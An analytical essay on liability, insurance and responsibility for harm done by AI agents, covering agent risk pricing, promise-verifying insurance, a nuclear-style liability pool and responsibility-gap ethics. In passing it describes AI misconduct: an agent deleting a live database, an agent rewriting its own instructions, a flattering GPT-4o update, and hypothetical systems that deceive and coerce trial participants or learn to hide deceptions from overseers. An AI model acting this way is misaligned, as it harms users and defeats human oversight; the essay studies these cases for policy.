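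When an update makes a system safer, the insurer charges too much. Customers who know how much safer their systems have become stop buying, and those who remain are riskier than average.

An insurer's risk also depends on how much its customers use their AI. Trout and colleagues estimate that from 2023 to 2025 reported AI incidents doubled each year while use grew about four and a half times a year, so the risk per use fell by more than half each year. They warn that these data are too noisy for strong conclusions. But if a single company followed the same pattern, its expected claims would still double every year, and premiums based on its number of employees would not keep up. Trout and colleagues want insurers to base prices on measured use and on fresh tests of each system.

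### Pricing from an agent's records

Xu and colleagues propose a more detailed method that prices each task from a record of what the agent did. Their software sorts the agent's actions into types such as reading, writing, paying and deleting. It scores each action on how irreversible it is, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, when it happens and how clearly any harm could be traced to it. It multiplies the other scores by the irreversibility score, so an action that only reads a file scores zero. The software then combines the result with what the customer stands to lose.

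The expected claim is

p × v × (1 − ρ) × the average insured loss,

where p is the chance of a loss, v reflects how clearly the agent caused it, and ρ is the share the customer bears. Suppose p is 2%, v is 0.8 and ρ is 10%, and a failure would cost $500,000. The customer pays the first $50,000, and the policy pays at most $250,000. The expected claim is then 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $250,000, or $3,600. If the same agent did the same thing to a test database worth $5,000, the expected claim would be zero, because the customer would bear the whole loss. A price based only on which model the customer uses could not distinguish these cases.

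In a simulation of 25,000 tasks, this method reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. The improvement is less impressive than it sounds because Xu and colleagues calculated the "true" losses with their own rules, from the same kind of records that the method uses to set prices. They did this because no insurer has a large set of real claims against agents. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels produced by these rules, which suggests that the rules are reasonable but not that the dollar amounts are right. Xu and colleagues accept that their figures are meant for comparing methods and are not final prices.

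A tougher test used 5,000 real records from coding agents. In pairs of one failed run and one successful run, the score ranked the failed run as riskier 63.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This makes the score somewhat informative, but a weak basis for setting a price. A neural network did only slightly better, at 67.6%, and its scores would be harder to explain to a customer.

The method may be more useful for preventing losses. On 1,000 real coding records, using it to choose which tasks to review reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. The method selected 18.8% of the tasks for review, while a panel of AI reviewers needed 51.3% for the same protection. However, the 72% figure depends on an assumption about how much loss a review prevents. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so human reviewers might prevent much less than assumed.

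Xu and colleagues restrict their method to agents with a defined job, fixed permissions and comparable past records. They exclude agents that improve themselves or create new goals. MJ Rathbun, which could rewrite its own personality, would therefore not qualify. An ordinary coding agent might qualify until its supplier replaced the model, after which the insurer would have to decide how much to rely on the old records. Li notes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that actuaries face a more basic problem because agents often leave thin records and do not behave the same way twice.

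### Insurance that checks the agent's promises

Hua and colleagues focus on making claims easy to verify rather than pricing risk accurately. Under their scheme, an agent's provider makes a specific promise, such as never emailing anyone outside an approved list, and puts money into an account it cannot freely withdraw from. Software records the agent's actions and regularly sends the user a signed fingerprint of the record, so the user can detect later tampering. A user who suspects a broken promise files a claim with a small deposit. An independent verifier checks the record against the promise, and the account pays out automatically if the agent broke the promise.

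The provider has three days to produce the record, and the user wins if it is missing or altered. This addresses a recurring problem in AI liability, because the provider holds the evidence and would lose by hiding it. The scheme also handles updates well, since a promise about emails covers the agent's actions whichever version of the model is running.

In tests on three sets of tasks, the scheme detected a violation in 451 (63.6%) of the 709 runs that contained one. It caught more than 90% of successful attacks in one set, where the forbidden acts were very specific, but under 20% of violations in a set of customer-service tasks. Changing the software to keep an explicit record of users' permissions raised the customer-service figure to about 60% and the overall figure to 79.8%. Recording cost less than one cent per session.

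False alarms could be a serious weakness of the scheme. With the improved records, it wrongly found a violation in 7.4% of clean runs. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 sessions contain a real violation, and users submit every session for checking. The scheme would pay about 80 valid claims and more than 700 invalid ones. The deposit would not deter this for long, because users lose it only when the verifier finds no violation. A provider would need much lower error rates, or payouts too small to make submitting every session worthwhile.

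Despite its name, the scheme is closer to a security deposit than to insurance, since each provider pays claims from its own money and providers don't pool their risk. In Hua and colleagues' example, the account holds ten times the payout for one claim. If a faulty update made the agent break the same promise to 1,000 users, the first ten would be paid and the rest would have to wait for the provider to add money. The scheme also handles only rules that software can check. For example, software could confirm that nobody had approved the exact command that deleted PocketOS's database, but not whether an agent gave careless advice.

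### Insurers as private regulators

Trout and colleagues hope that insurers will make AI safer as well as paying for its failures. An insurer loses money when its customers have accidents, so it has a reason to find out which precautions work, demand them and offer discounts for them. Insurers have improved safety before. American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment for fire risk, and building codes later incorporated its standards. From the 1980s, insurers shared their malpractice claims with American anaesthetists, who used them to develop safer practices. Premiums fell by 15–25% for doctors who adopted these practices, and deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better equipment and training presumably explain some of the fall in deaths.

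Cyber insurance is a closer comparison because its risks also change quickly and spread between companies, but its record is much weaker. Insurers kept their claims data to themselves for years, and the major ones formed a partnership to share it only in 2021. They eventually pushed customers to adopt basic protections such as a second login step, but Trout and colleagues concede that stronger demands earlier could have reduced the ransomware surge that drove up premiums in 2020 and 2021. Competition was one reason for the delay, since a customer who dislikes an insurer's safety requirements can buy from a less demanding rival.

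An insurer also receives only part of the savings from any improvement it pays for. Suppose research into agent safety would cost $5 million and prevent $20 million of insured losses across the market. An insurer with a tenth of the market would save $2 million, so it would not fund the research on its own, even though the industry would gain a net $15 million. Trout and colleagues therefore urge insurers to share data and fund research together. They argue that insurers have less to gain from hoarding AI data because it goes out of date within months. That is plausible, but the data would also be less useful to the insurers that receive it.

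Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have helped customers conceal damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. That reduces the insurer's costs but hides dangers from everyone else. Trout and colleagues think governments will have to require companies to report serious incidents, so even they do not expect insurers to regulate AI alone.

AI insurers could still do better than cyber insurers did, because a quarterly test of what an agent does is a stronger check than the annual questionnaires many cyber insurers relied on. But an insurer only has a financial reason to prevent the losses it covers. If it excludes defamation by AI, it gains nothing when a customer's agent stops defaming people. If an agent could do $1 billion of damage and the policy pays at most $50 million, the insurer has no stake in the other $950 million. This is one reason some people want governments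 to share the largest risks.

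## Losses larger than any company can pay: the nuclear insurance model

If an AI system helped someone release a pandemic virus or black out a country, the damage could exceed both the developer's assets and the limit of any insurance policy. For scale, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) gives estimates of $125 billion in damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion in costs to the United States from the coronavirus pandemic. American nuclear power companies faced a smaller version of this problem in the 1950s, and several proposals for AI borrow from the law that Congress passed to deal with it.

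### Why liability stops deterring

Like Arbel and colleagues' A-corps, a large developer has no further financial reason to be careful once the possible damage exceeds its assets. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose system might do $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three levels of precaution. In the table, each total is the cost of the precautions plus the expected loss, assuming strict liability:

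| Precautions | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total for society | Total for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society does best with the comprehensive precautions, but the developer does best with the basic ones.

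Ramakrishnan uses this example to argue for negligence over strict liability. A developer that can avoid liability by being careful has a reason to take more care, even if bankruptcy limits what it can lose. The figures support this if courts would accept the advanced precautions as reasonable, because the developer can then spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is better than the $60 million total for the basic ones. But if courts would accept only the comprehensive precautions, the developer is better off taking the basic ones and risking bankruptcy. No liability rule can give a company a financial reason to spend $200 million when doing nothing has an expected cost of $100 million.

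Insurance could fill the gap if insurers sold enough of it. But insurers have to hold enough money for their worst years, and nobody can say how large an AI catastrophe could be, especially if many customers share a model. They therefore limit how much they will cover. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor at Touro University, put the largest policies at about $10 billion. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so such a policy would cover about 1,000 deaths.

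### How the Price-Anderson Act works

In the early years of nuclear power, American utilities largely refused to build plants without affordable insurance, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. If a large reactor had a serious accident today, the money for the public would come in four steps:

1. The site's own insurance pays up to $500 million. Every site must have this cover, and the only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. NRC, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025 for a site with one reactor.
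2. If the damage is greater, the owners of all the country's large reactors contribute equally, up to $158 million per reactor. Congressional Research Service (2025) counts 95 covered reactors, so this step can raise about $15 billion. The owners pay only after an accident, in annual instalments.
3. If a court finds that claims may exceed both amounts, each owner can owe up to 5% more, or $7.9 million per reactor. This adds about $750 million.
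4. Beyond that, the owners owe nothing, and Congress has to decide whether to provide more relief.

The total is a little over $16 billion. The site's insurance covers the public's claims even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident, so victims do not have to work out which company to sue. Lawyers call this channelling liability to the operator. For the most serious releases of radiation, the operator must also give up most of its usual defences, which makes its liability close to strict.

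The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and legal expenses, well within the first step. The Act worked for this modest accident, but the second step has never been used, so nobody knows how well the Act would work in a catastrophe.

Critics call the cap a subsidy. *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (2020) cites a 1990 economics paper with "subsidy" in its title and notes that the cap was only $560 million from 1959 to 1982. The subsidy's value depends on the chance of an accident whose damage exceeds the cap. If the worst accident would do $100 billion of damage, about $84 billion would be uncovered. If each reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of such an accident each year, the subsidy is worth $84,000 per reactor per year. At a chance of one in 10,000, it is worth $8.4 million.

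Defenders can reply that few utilities could pay $100 billion anyway, and that the shared contributions give victims money they might not otherwise get. This is a good answer on compensation but a weaker one on deterrence. A utility with $50 billion in assets would owe the public only about $166 million per reactor for an accident at its own plant, the same as every other owner. The risk of losing the plant is a strong reason for care, but the Act adds little to it, so much of the remaining pressure to prevent accidents has to come from regulators and inspectors.

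### Trout's version for AI

Before *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, its first author, Cristian Trout, had proposed a similar system for developers of the most powerful AI models. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) would apply it to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers might define these by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure or the involvement of critical infrastructure. The developer would be strictly liable, and nobody else would be liable. The law would cap the developer's liability and require insurance.

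Bankruptcy already limits what companies pay for the harm they cause. Trout would set a legal cap on liability well above what developers could pay themselves and require them to insure up to it, so victims would get more than they do now. Trout doubts that a cap far above, say, $200 billion would make developers take more care, since it would probably just make them develop less.

Compulsory insurance also deals with over-optimism. The developers that move fastest are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, and a premium makes them pay now for a loss they do not expect. Because the insurers would have to pool their money, they would not lose customers to a less demanding rival, as cyber insurers did. Trout expects such a pool to inspect developers, fund safety research and press for stricter rules. The nuclear pool's engineers already inspect power plants. When a utility ignored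 warnings from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the regulator, which led to the chief executive being fired.

The money for a $200 billion cap would be harder to find, since the cap is 20 times the largest policies Weil described. If five developers shared it equally after a disaster, as reactor owners would, each would owe $40 billion. Trout expects governments to help with risks that private insurers cannot cover at all. European nuclear law already uses public money in this way. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes a minimum of €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from other member states.

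Friedman would use only the shared-liability part of the nuclear model. If a developer could not pay for a catastrophe, the other developers would cover the rest in proportion to their own riskiness, which a regulator might estimate from their computing power and AI revenue. Each developer would then have a reason to watch its rivals and share safety tools with them. A reckless company could still take risks at its rivals' expense, but Friedman's main answer is that the rivals would pay only after that company had used up its own money. Sharing liability would not raise enough for the largest disasters, however. Weil estimates in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that it increases the amount companies can pay less than tenfold.

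### Where the comparison with reactors fails

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines, but acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear. By contrast, engineers know how a reactor works and can trace how a failed pump might lead to a release of radiation. The NRC assesses every operating plant and reports changes in its performance each quarter. Nuclear insurers can therefore estimate the risk at each site without having seen many accidents. Nobody can yet work out what an AI model might do by examining its weights in the same way.

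A reactor's owner also needs the regulator's approval for major safety changes, whereas Cursor could replace its model up to 1,752 times a year. A yearly policy for a company like that would insure its way of making models rather than any particular model. An insurer could cover only versions that had passed agreed tests, an approach similar to the change control plan for a medical device. That would work when the developer retrains the model, but not when changes are made elsewhere. The operator of the AI agent MJ Rathbun, for example, let it rewrite its own instructions on the operator's computer. If such an agent caused a catastrophe, the developer would have to pay under Trout's scheme for a change it never saw, and the operator who allowed the change would not be liable.

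Trout would excuse operators because they can do less to prevent harm as AI systems become more autonomous. This makes sense for a company that uses a locked model over the internet, but less sense for someone who controls an agent's memory and permissions. The scheme could still make the developer pay first but let its insurer recover money from a careless operator, as British motor insurers can from whoever caused an accident. This would lose some of the simplicity that makes channelling attractive.

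Reactors are also easier to locate and shut down than AI systems. Inspectors can measure the source of a radiation release, whereas the victims of a cyberattack may never learn that the hacker used AI. A developer cannot recall copies of a model after publishing its weights.

Weil's more basic objection, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, is that capping liability makes sense only if the main aim is to compensate victims. Regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, so it matters less if a cap weakens the owners' financial incentive to prevent accidents. Nobody knows how to write equally reliable rules for advanced AI, so Weil wants developers to pay the full cost of the risks they create.

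### Charging for the catastrophe that did not happen

Courts cannot collect that cost after a catastrophe, because the company would be bankrupt or the courts might no longer function. Weil therefore proposes that courts collect it after smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. In one example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug and cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them. Some fall ill and sue. The developer would compensate them and also pay punitive damages for the risk that a more patient system with the same flaw would have done something far worse.

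Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $1 million. If there is also a 1% chance of a smaller accident that reveals the danger, a court must charge 100 times as much in that accident for the developer to expect to pay $1 million:

damages = (p × L) / q = (0.000001 × $1 trillion) / 0.01 = $100 million,

where p is the chance of the catastrophe, L its cost and q the chance of the revealing accident.

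Weil's own formula, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, divides the charge among several victims:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A).

S is one victim's share of the punitive damages, and N is the expected uninsurable harm. C_P is that victim's own loss, and C_T is the total expected loss from accidents small enough to compensate. The last fraction raises the award if preventing this kind of accident would also do more than average to prevent the catastrophe. If the 1% accident would injure one person and cost $2 million, C_T is 1% of that, or $20,000. With the last fraction set at one, S is $1 million × $2 million / $20,000, or $100 million again.

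But Weil suggests that courts could estimate C_T from the harm the system has done. In this example, that estimate would be $2 million, reducing the award to $1 million. The developer would have only a 1% chance of paying it, so its expected payment would be $10,000 for a risk worth $1 million. A court would instead have to estimate how likely the accident was before it happened, which is much harder than adding up the losses.

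The chance of the catastrophe is even harder to estimate. The right award is $100 million if that chance is one in a million, but $10 billion if it is one in 10,000 and $1 million if it is one in 100 million. Weil suggests estimating how likely the system is to be capable of each kind of disaster, and how likely it would be to cause that disaster if it were capable. Tests can help with the first estimate. But by the 3/n rule, ruling out a one-in-a-million failure takes about three million clean trials, and nobody can run realistic trials of a disaster that would end civilisation.

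Weil told AXRP that juries need only be roughly right, provided they are not biased in one direction. This is true if their errors cancel out in dollars, but errors in estimating tiny probabilities may not. Suppose the true chance is one in a million, but half of juries put it at one in 10,000 and the other half at one in 100 million, each wrong by a factor of 100. The average award would be about $5 billion, 50 times the correct amount of $100 million.

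The proposal also depends on warnings being much more common than catastrophes. In the example there are 10,000 revealing accidents for every catastrophe, so dividing the $1 trillion among them comes to $100 million each. If there were only ten, each would come to $100 billion, more than most companies could pay. Weil accepts that the proposal would deter little if developers expect few warnings.

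Updates could make warnings rarer without making the system safer. Suppose a developer retrains its model after each minor deception, and the model learns to avoid only the deceptions that people notice. Accidents that reveal the risk become 100 times rarer, while the chance of a catastrophe stays the same. The correct award for the next such accident would rise from $100 million to $10 billion, even though the developer's safety record had improved. Weil recognises the danger that developers will remove the warnings and leave the risk. The last fraction in the formula is meant to address this, but somebody would have to measure it again for each important update.

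American law would have to change as well. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. The Constitution also limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation, and in the example they are 50 times the victim's loss. Weil also acknowledges that there is no precedent for basing them on harm that did not happen.

### What negligence law can already do

Weil argues that courts in negligence cases consider whether a company took proper precautions, not whether it should have released a dangerous system at all. Ramakrishnan disagrees. A Pennsylvania court has held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use, and courts could apply the same reasoning to an AI model. A developer that argued in its defense that nobody could have made its system safe would run a high risk of punitive damages.

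Proving causation may also be easier than Weil fears. If a developer skipped a safety test, the victim would normally have to show that the test would have prevented the injury. But courts have often relaxed such requirements. Many presume, for example, that a victim would have heeded a warning that a company failed to give. Ramakrishnan would also let a jury infer negligence when a model does something clearly unacceptable, such as stealing. This would particularly help victims when a system has changed since the accident, because they would not have to reconstruct exactly how its developer had trained it.

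Ramakrishnan's most serious concern is that any kind of liability can discourage developers from looking for dangers, because investigating a danger creates evidence that the developer knew about it. Liability can also favour the riskier way of releasing a model. A developer that publishes a model's weights keeps no logs of their use, so a victim will find it harder to prove that a hacker used that model. Weil's punitive damages depend on what the developer knew or should have known. Including what it "should have known" reduces the incentive to avoid looking, but a court may struggle to decide what a test nobody ran would have found. Ramakrishnan concludes that government or independent experts must check developers before anyone is harmed.

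### Bills on catastrophic harm

None of the main American proposals on catastrophic AI harm follows the nuclear model closely. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill from a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, would make developers strictly liable for disasters such as those that kill at least 100 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. If one developer had retrained another's model, a victim could recover the full amount from either. Developers who publish weights would remain liable for five years. But the bill neither caps liability nor requires insurance, so a developer with $5 billion could still pay no more than that toward $200 billion of damage.

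The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would free a developer from liability for critical harms if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. OpenAI supports the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The bill would not guarantee victims any money. Reactor owners also have limited liability, but in return they must buy insurance and pay into a common fund.

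Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration now favours liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Further conflict over who should pay is likely. Compulsory insurance for AI developers still seems to be mainly an academic proposal.

### Should developers have to insure?

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers could make AI much safer. Insurers have few past incidents to learn from, cannot easily assess a developer's systems and do not know which precautions work best. Schwarcz and Wolff would start by requiring companies to report risks and incidents, as a 2025 California law does. Trout's single pool would answer the objection about competition, but it could not supply the missing data or explain how a model works. It could still require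 access to each new version before covering it, which a regulator without legal powers cannot do.

As with other AI policies, insurers would have no incentive to reduce losses above the policy limit. The nuclear pool covers only the first $500 million of a possible $16 billion, so it has no financial reason to make a $10 billion accident less severe. An AI insurer might similarly demand good security to keep criminals from stealing a model, but gain nothing from an emergency plan that would halve the damage after a theft.

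In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) describes the legal scholar Kevin Frazier's argument that a patchwork of state liability rules would hold back innovation and hurt smaller developers. Weil replies that liability slows a release only when the expected harm begins to rival the benefits, which is when society should want caution. This assumes that the developer receives most of the benefits, but Ramakrishnan points out that much of the value of AI goes to other people. Suppose a new model would bring society $5 billion of benefits and $2 billion of expected harm, but its developer would earn only $1 billion. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would not release the model, and society would lose $3 billion in net benefits. A public subsidy for the insurance could correct this, but someone would first have to estimate both the harm and the benefits.

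## Who is responsible when nobody could have foreseen it: ethical arguments and standards

Compulsory insurance can compensate victims without anyone deciding who was at fault, but many victims also want to know whether somebody did wrong. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that when a machine keeps learning in use, sometimes nobody has done wrong. The paper introduced the idea of a responsibility gap, and much of the later debate responds to it.

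### Three premises

The argument needs three premises:

1. People are to blame for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. The maker and the user of a learning machine cannot predict or control some of what it does.
3. Nobody else can either.

It follows that nobody is to blame for some of the harm these machines do.

Ordinary machines rarely raise this problem, because users can learn from the manual what to expect. Matthias holds the user responsible if a candle burns down a house in normal use, and the manufacturer responsible if the candle explodes. No manual can describe a learning machine as reliably, because its behaviour depends partly on what has happened to it since the sale.

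In one of the paper's examples, lifts learn an office tower's traffic by trial and error. One day they leave an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since installation. Its programmers could not have prevented every such mistake, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias thinks people need these machines too much to give them up, so they will have to address the responsibility gap through law and morality.

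### What a maker can foresee

The maker of the lifts can predict a good deal about millions of trips, even though it cannot predict any single one. Suppose, with invented figures, that people make 2,000 trips a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a half-hour wait. Over ten years that comes to 7.3 million trips, so the maker should expect about seven such waits and can be more than 99.9% sure of at least one. Even without knowing who will be stranded, it can add a rule, outside the part that learns, that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes. Matthias rightly notes that such statistics do not guarantee that an error won't happen, and dismisses them for that reason. But a careful maker only needs to know that an error is likely enough to be worth preventing.

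Another example in the paper is software that looks for lung cancer where no specialist is available. Its designers deliberately accept more false alarms to miss fewer cancers. If nobody is to blame for a false alarm, it is because that choice was sensible, not because nobody could have foreseen the error.

The premise that responsibility requires knowledge and control is too strong if it refers to the moment of harm. A driver who falls asleep has neither when the car leaves the road, but is still to blame for driving while exhausted. *Find the Gap* adds that people routinely lack full knowledge and control of their own actions, so if that removed responsibility, it would be hard to hold anyone responsible for anything. On this view, blame is a social practice that is justified because it makes people more responsible. Blaming the lift maker for leaving out the five-minute rule would teach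 other makers to include one.

Under existing negligence law, only the general kind of harm must have been foreseeable. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) go further, arguing that because published incidents have shown agents exceeding their instructions, an agent's unpredictability is itself a foreseeable risk and cannot excuse the deployer. They conclude that a responsible director could not authorise such an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it.

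This leaves harm of a kind that nobody could have foreseen after reasonable testing, and that nobody had a chance to stop once it began. Such harm is possible, but probably much rarer than Matthias suggests. The excuse that nobody could have foreseen the harm also gets weaker each time someone uses it, because once a case is published, similar harms become foreseeable.

The assumption that nobody else had enough control is doubtful too. Kiener (2025) argues that AI leaves many people responsible, rather than no one. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users fits this description fairly well. Nobody who worked on just one of its changes caused the whole problem, but the people who approved the release knew about the expert testers' doubts. Such cases are difficult because everyone involved can blame someone else.

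### Answering for the decision to release

Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts if it failed to advertise their dangers, but treats this as a separate issue. Many critics consider it the main issue, because someone chose to release a system that they knew would change. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, adapts an example from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci in which a hospital's managers let a machine divide the budget among treatments and something goes wrong. The managers would have been responsible for the result if they had made the decision themselves, so Di Nucci sees no reason why handing it over should excuse them.

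Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that there is a responsibility gap. As Danaher explains the argument, either the harm traces back to a person, who is then responsible, or it does not, in which case it would be wrong to blame anyone. The logic seems sound, but a practical problem remains. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that people who can expect to escape blame have less reason to prevent harm, which would be a problem even if they all escaped it fairly.

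Blaming people for the decision to release a system has a limit, because it holds them responsible only for the risk they took, not for the outcome. If two companies release equally well-tested systems and only one system injures somebody, the companies deserve the same blame, which may be none. A surgeon is in a similar position when a patient dies of a rare complication they had discussed beforehand. With a learning system, however, the company makes a new decision whenever it issues a new version or leaves the system running after a warning sign, so it may be to blame for continuing even if the original release was reasonable.

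Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A court may soon have to consider these choices, which people made before the attacks and could control even if they could not predict each attack.

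### Accepting responsibility in advance

Someone could also agree beforehand to accept responsibility for whatever a learning system does. In Matthias's account of ordinary machines, a person similarly accepts responsibility for a machine by switching it on and following the manual.

Accepting responsibility in advance works better for compensation than for blame. A promise to pay can bind a company whether or not it could have prevented the harm. But if the doctor named on Doctronic's AI prescription renewals agreed to answer for all of them, it would still be unfair to blame the doctor for a renewal they could not have stopped, for a patient they had never dealt with. The doctor would have consented to be a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they did not control. Accepting responsibility changes what a person deserves if it comes with the power to see what the system is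 doing and switch it off. Someone who takes on that power and then neglects it has done wrong in the ordinary sense.

### Blame, explanation and compensation

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the debate has treated four problems as one. A culpability gap exists when nobody deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their own conduct because they don't understand the system they used, as when a doctor cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation of an official decision, perhaps because a private company built the software behind it. An active responsibility gap exists when the people who design or use a system are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or are unable or unwilling to meet it. A locked system or a large bureaucracy without AI can also create any of these gaps.

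Compensation is a further question. Danaher cites a European Commission report on self-driving vehicles that lists a separate compensation gap, in which nobody pays damages. The cyclist in the British example, whose leg broke when a newly updated car turned across her path, shows how these things can come apart:

| What the cyclist may want | Who could provide it | Does the insurer's £60,000 settle it? |
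|---|---|---|
| Compensation for her losses | The insurer | Yes |
| An explanation of why the car turned | The company that wrote the software and holds the records | No |
| Blame for whoever did wrong | Nobody, unless someone tested the update carelessly | No |
| Fewer such accidents in future | The company | Only indirectly, if claims or higher premiums make it improve the software |

Insurance can provide compensation because it doesn't matter whose money the victim receives. An explanation has to come from someone who knows what happened, and blame is fair only if the person blamed did wrong. Quick payment can make an explanation less likely, because a fully compensated victim no longer needs to prove how the accident happened. A British motor insurer still has a reason to investigate, since it can try to recover its money from the company. A public fund that could not recover its money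 would have much less reason to investigate, so the law would need to require an inquiry. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "legal solutionism" for the hope that new liability rules alone can fill every gap.

### Gaps worth accepting

Danaher argues that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Some choices are tragic, meaning that every option leaves a moral duty unmet. A doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50, will fail the other and may suffer guilt and blame for a choice with no right answer. Passing the choice to another person only moves the distress, but a machine presumably feels none. This brings relief only if people don't then blame whoever used the machine.

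The proposal covers only tragic choices and reliable systems, and people should openly debate whether to delegate such choices before doing so. If the machine does serious unexpected harm, social insurance funds could compensate the victims. Danaher also accepts that companies might disguise ordinary carelessness as tragedy. Facebook, for example, pointed to the complexity of its software when critics blamed it for facilitating antisemitic advertisements.

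The argument is plausible for scarce hospital treatment, but it would excuse very little of the harm in the earlier cases, since acts such as deleting a live database are not moral dilemmas. Learning after deployment also weakens the argument where it does apply. Danaher compares delegating a decision to a machine with delegating it to an arbitrator, which can be blameless whatever the arbitrator decides. Suppose a hospital, after public debate, adopts a system that gives ventilators to the patients most likely to survive. Retraining then makes it favour patients who will need a ventilator for the shortest time, a rule that nobody debated. The hospital now has, in effect, a different arbitrator and would have to justify the delegation again.

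### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would address all four of their gaps by designing systems, including the people and institutions around them, for "meaningful human control". Santoni de Sio and the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for this in 2018. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation. The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

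A system can be under human control in this sense without anyone operating it. Uber's car in Tempe failed the tracking condition even though a driver sat behind the wheel. A woman crossing the road is an obvious reason to slow down, but the software could not assign the goal of crossing to a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. By contrast, a lift door that reliably reopens when it touches someone can meet both conditions with nobody watching, as long as an engineer understands how it works and takes responsibility for it.

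Learning after release can improve a system's ability to meet the tracking condition. Cursor's Tab learned to show fewer suggestions that programmers did not want, which brought its behavior closer to their reasons. But a system learns only from the reasons reflected in its feedback. If Composer writes an insecure login page, the customers put at risk give Composer no feedback, so someone has to test each changed version on their behalf.

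Tracing is harder to maintain, because a person's understanding goes out of date. If an engineer needs a week to understand one version and a new one comes out every five hours, 33 more will have appeared by the end of the week. The engineer can't study every version at that speed, but can understand limits that stay fixed while the model changes. If a bank refuses any transfer above $500 from a company's payment agent, the engineer knows the most the company can lose on one transfer, whichever version requests it. The company could still lose $50,000 over a hundred such transfers, so the bank would need to limit the daily total as well.

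Fixed limits of this kind let a learning system keep meeting the tracing condition, but only if the system cannot change them. If an agent can rewrite its own restrictions, or a supplier changes them without notice, there may be nobody who understands what the agent can now do. The operator should then suspend the agent or reduce its permissions until someone has checked its new capabilities.

### Singapore's framework for agents

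Standards can narrow a responsibility gap by giving people duties before anything goes wrong. If a company requires an engineer to retest an agent after every update, skipping the test is a failure the engineer could foresee and control, even if nobody could have foreseen the harm that followed. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched in January 2026, recommends many such duties for organisations that use agents. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

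The framework starts with permissions. An agent should have only the tools and data its task requires, and users should not be able to give it more authority than they have themselves. The first rule might have saved PocketOS's database, since a routine job in a test system did not require a token that could erase live data. The second would not have, because Jer Crane had every right to delete the database.

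The January text then divides responsibility among senior managers, who set the permitted uses; product teams, who test and monitor the agent; security staff; and users, who report faults. It gives each agent its own identity, which the organisation may need to tie to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. A human user is the best choice if the aim is to have someone answer for the agent, because members of a department can each assume that a colleague is watching, and a supervising agent cannot accept blame.

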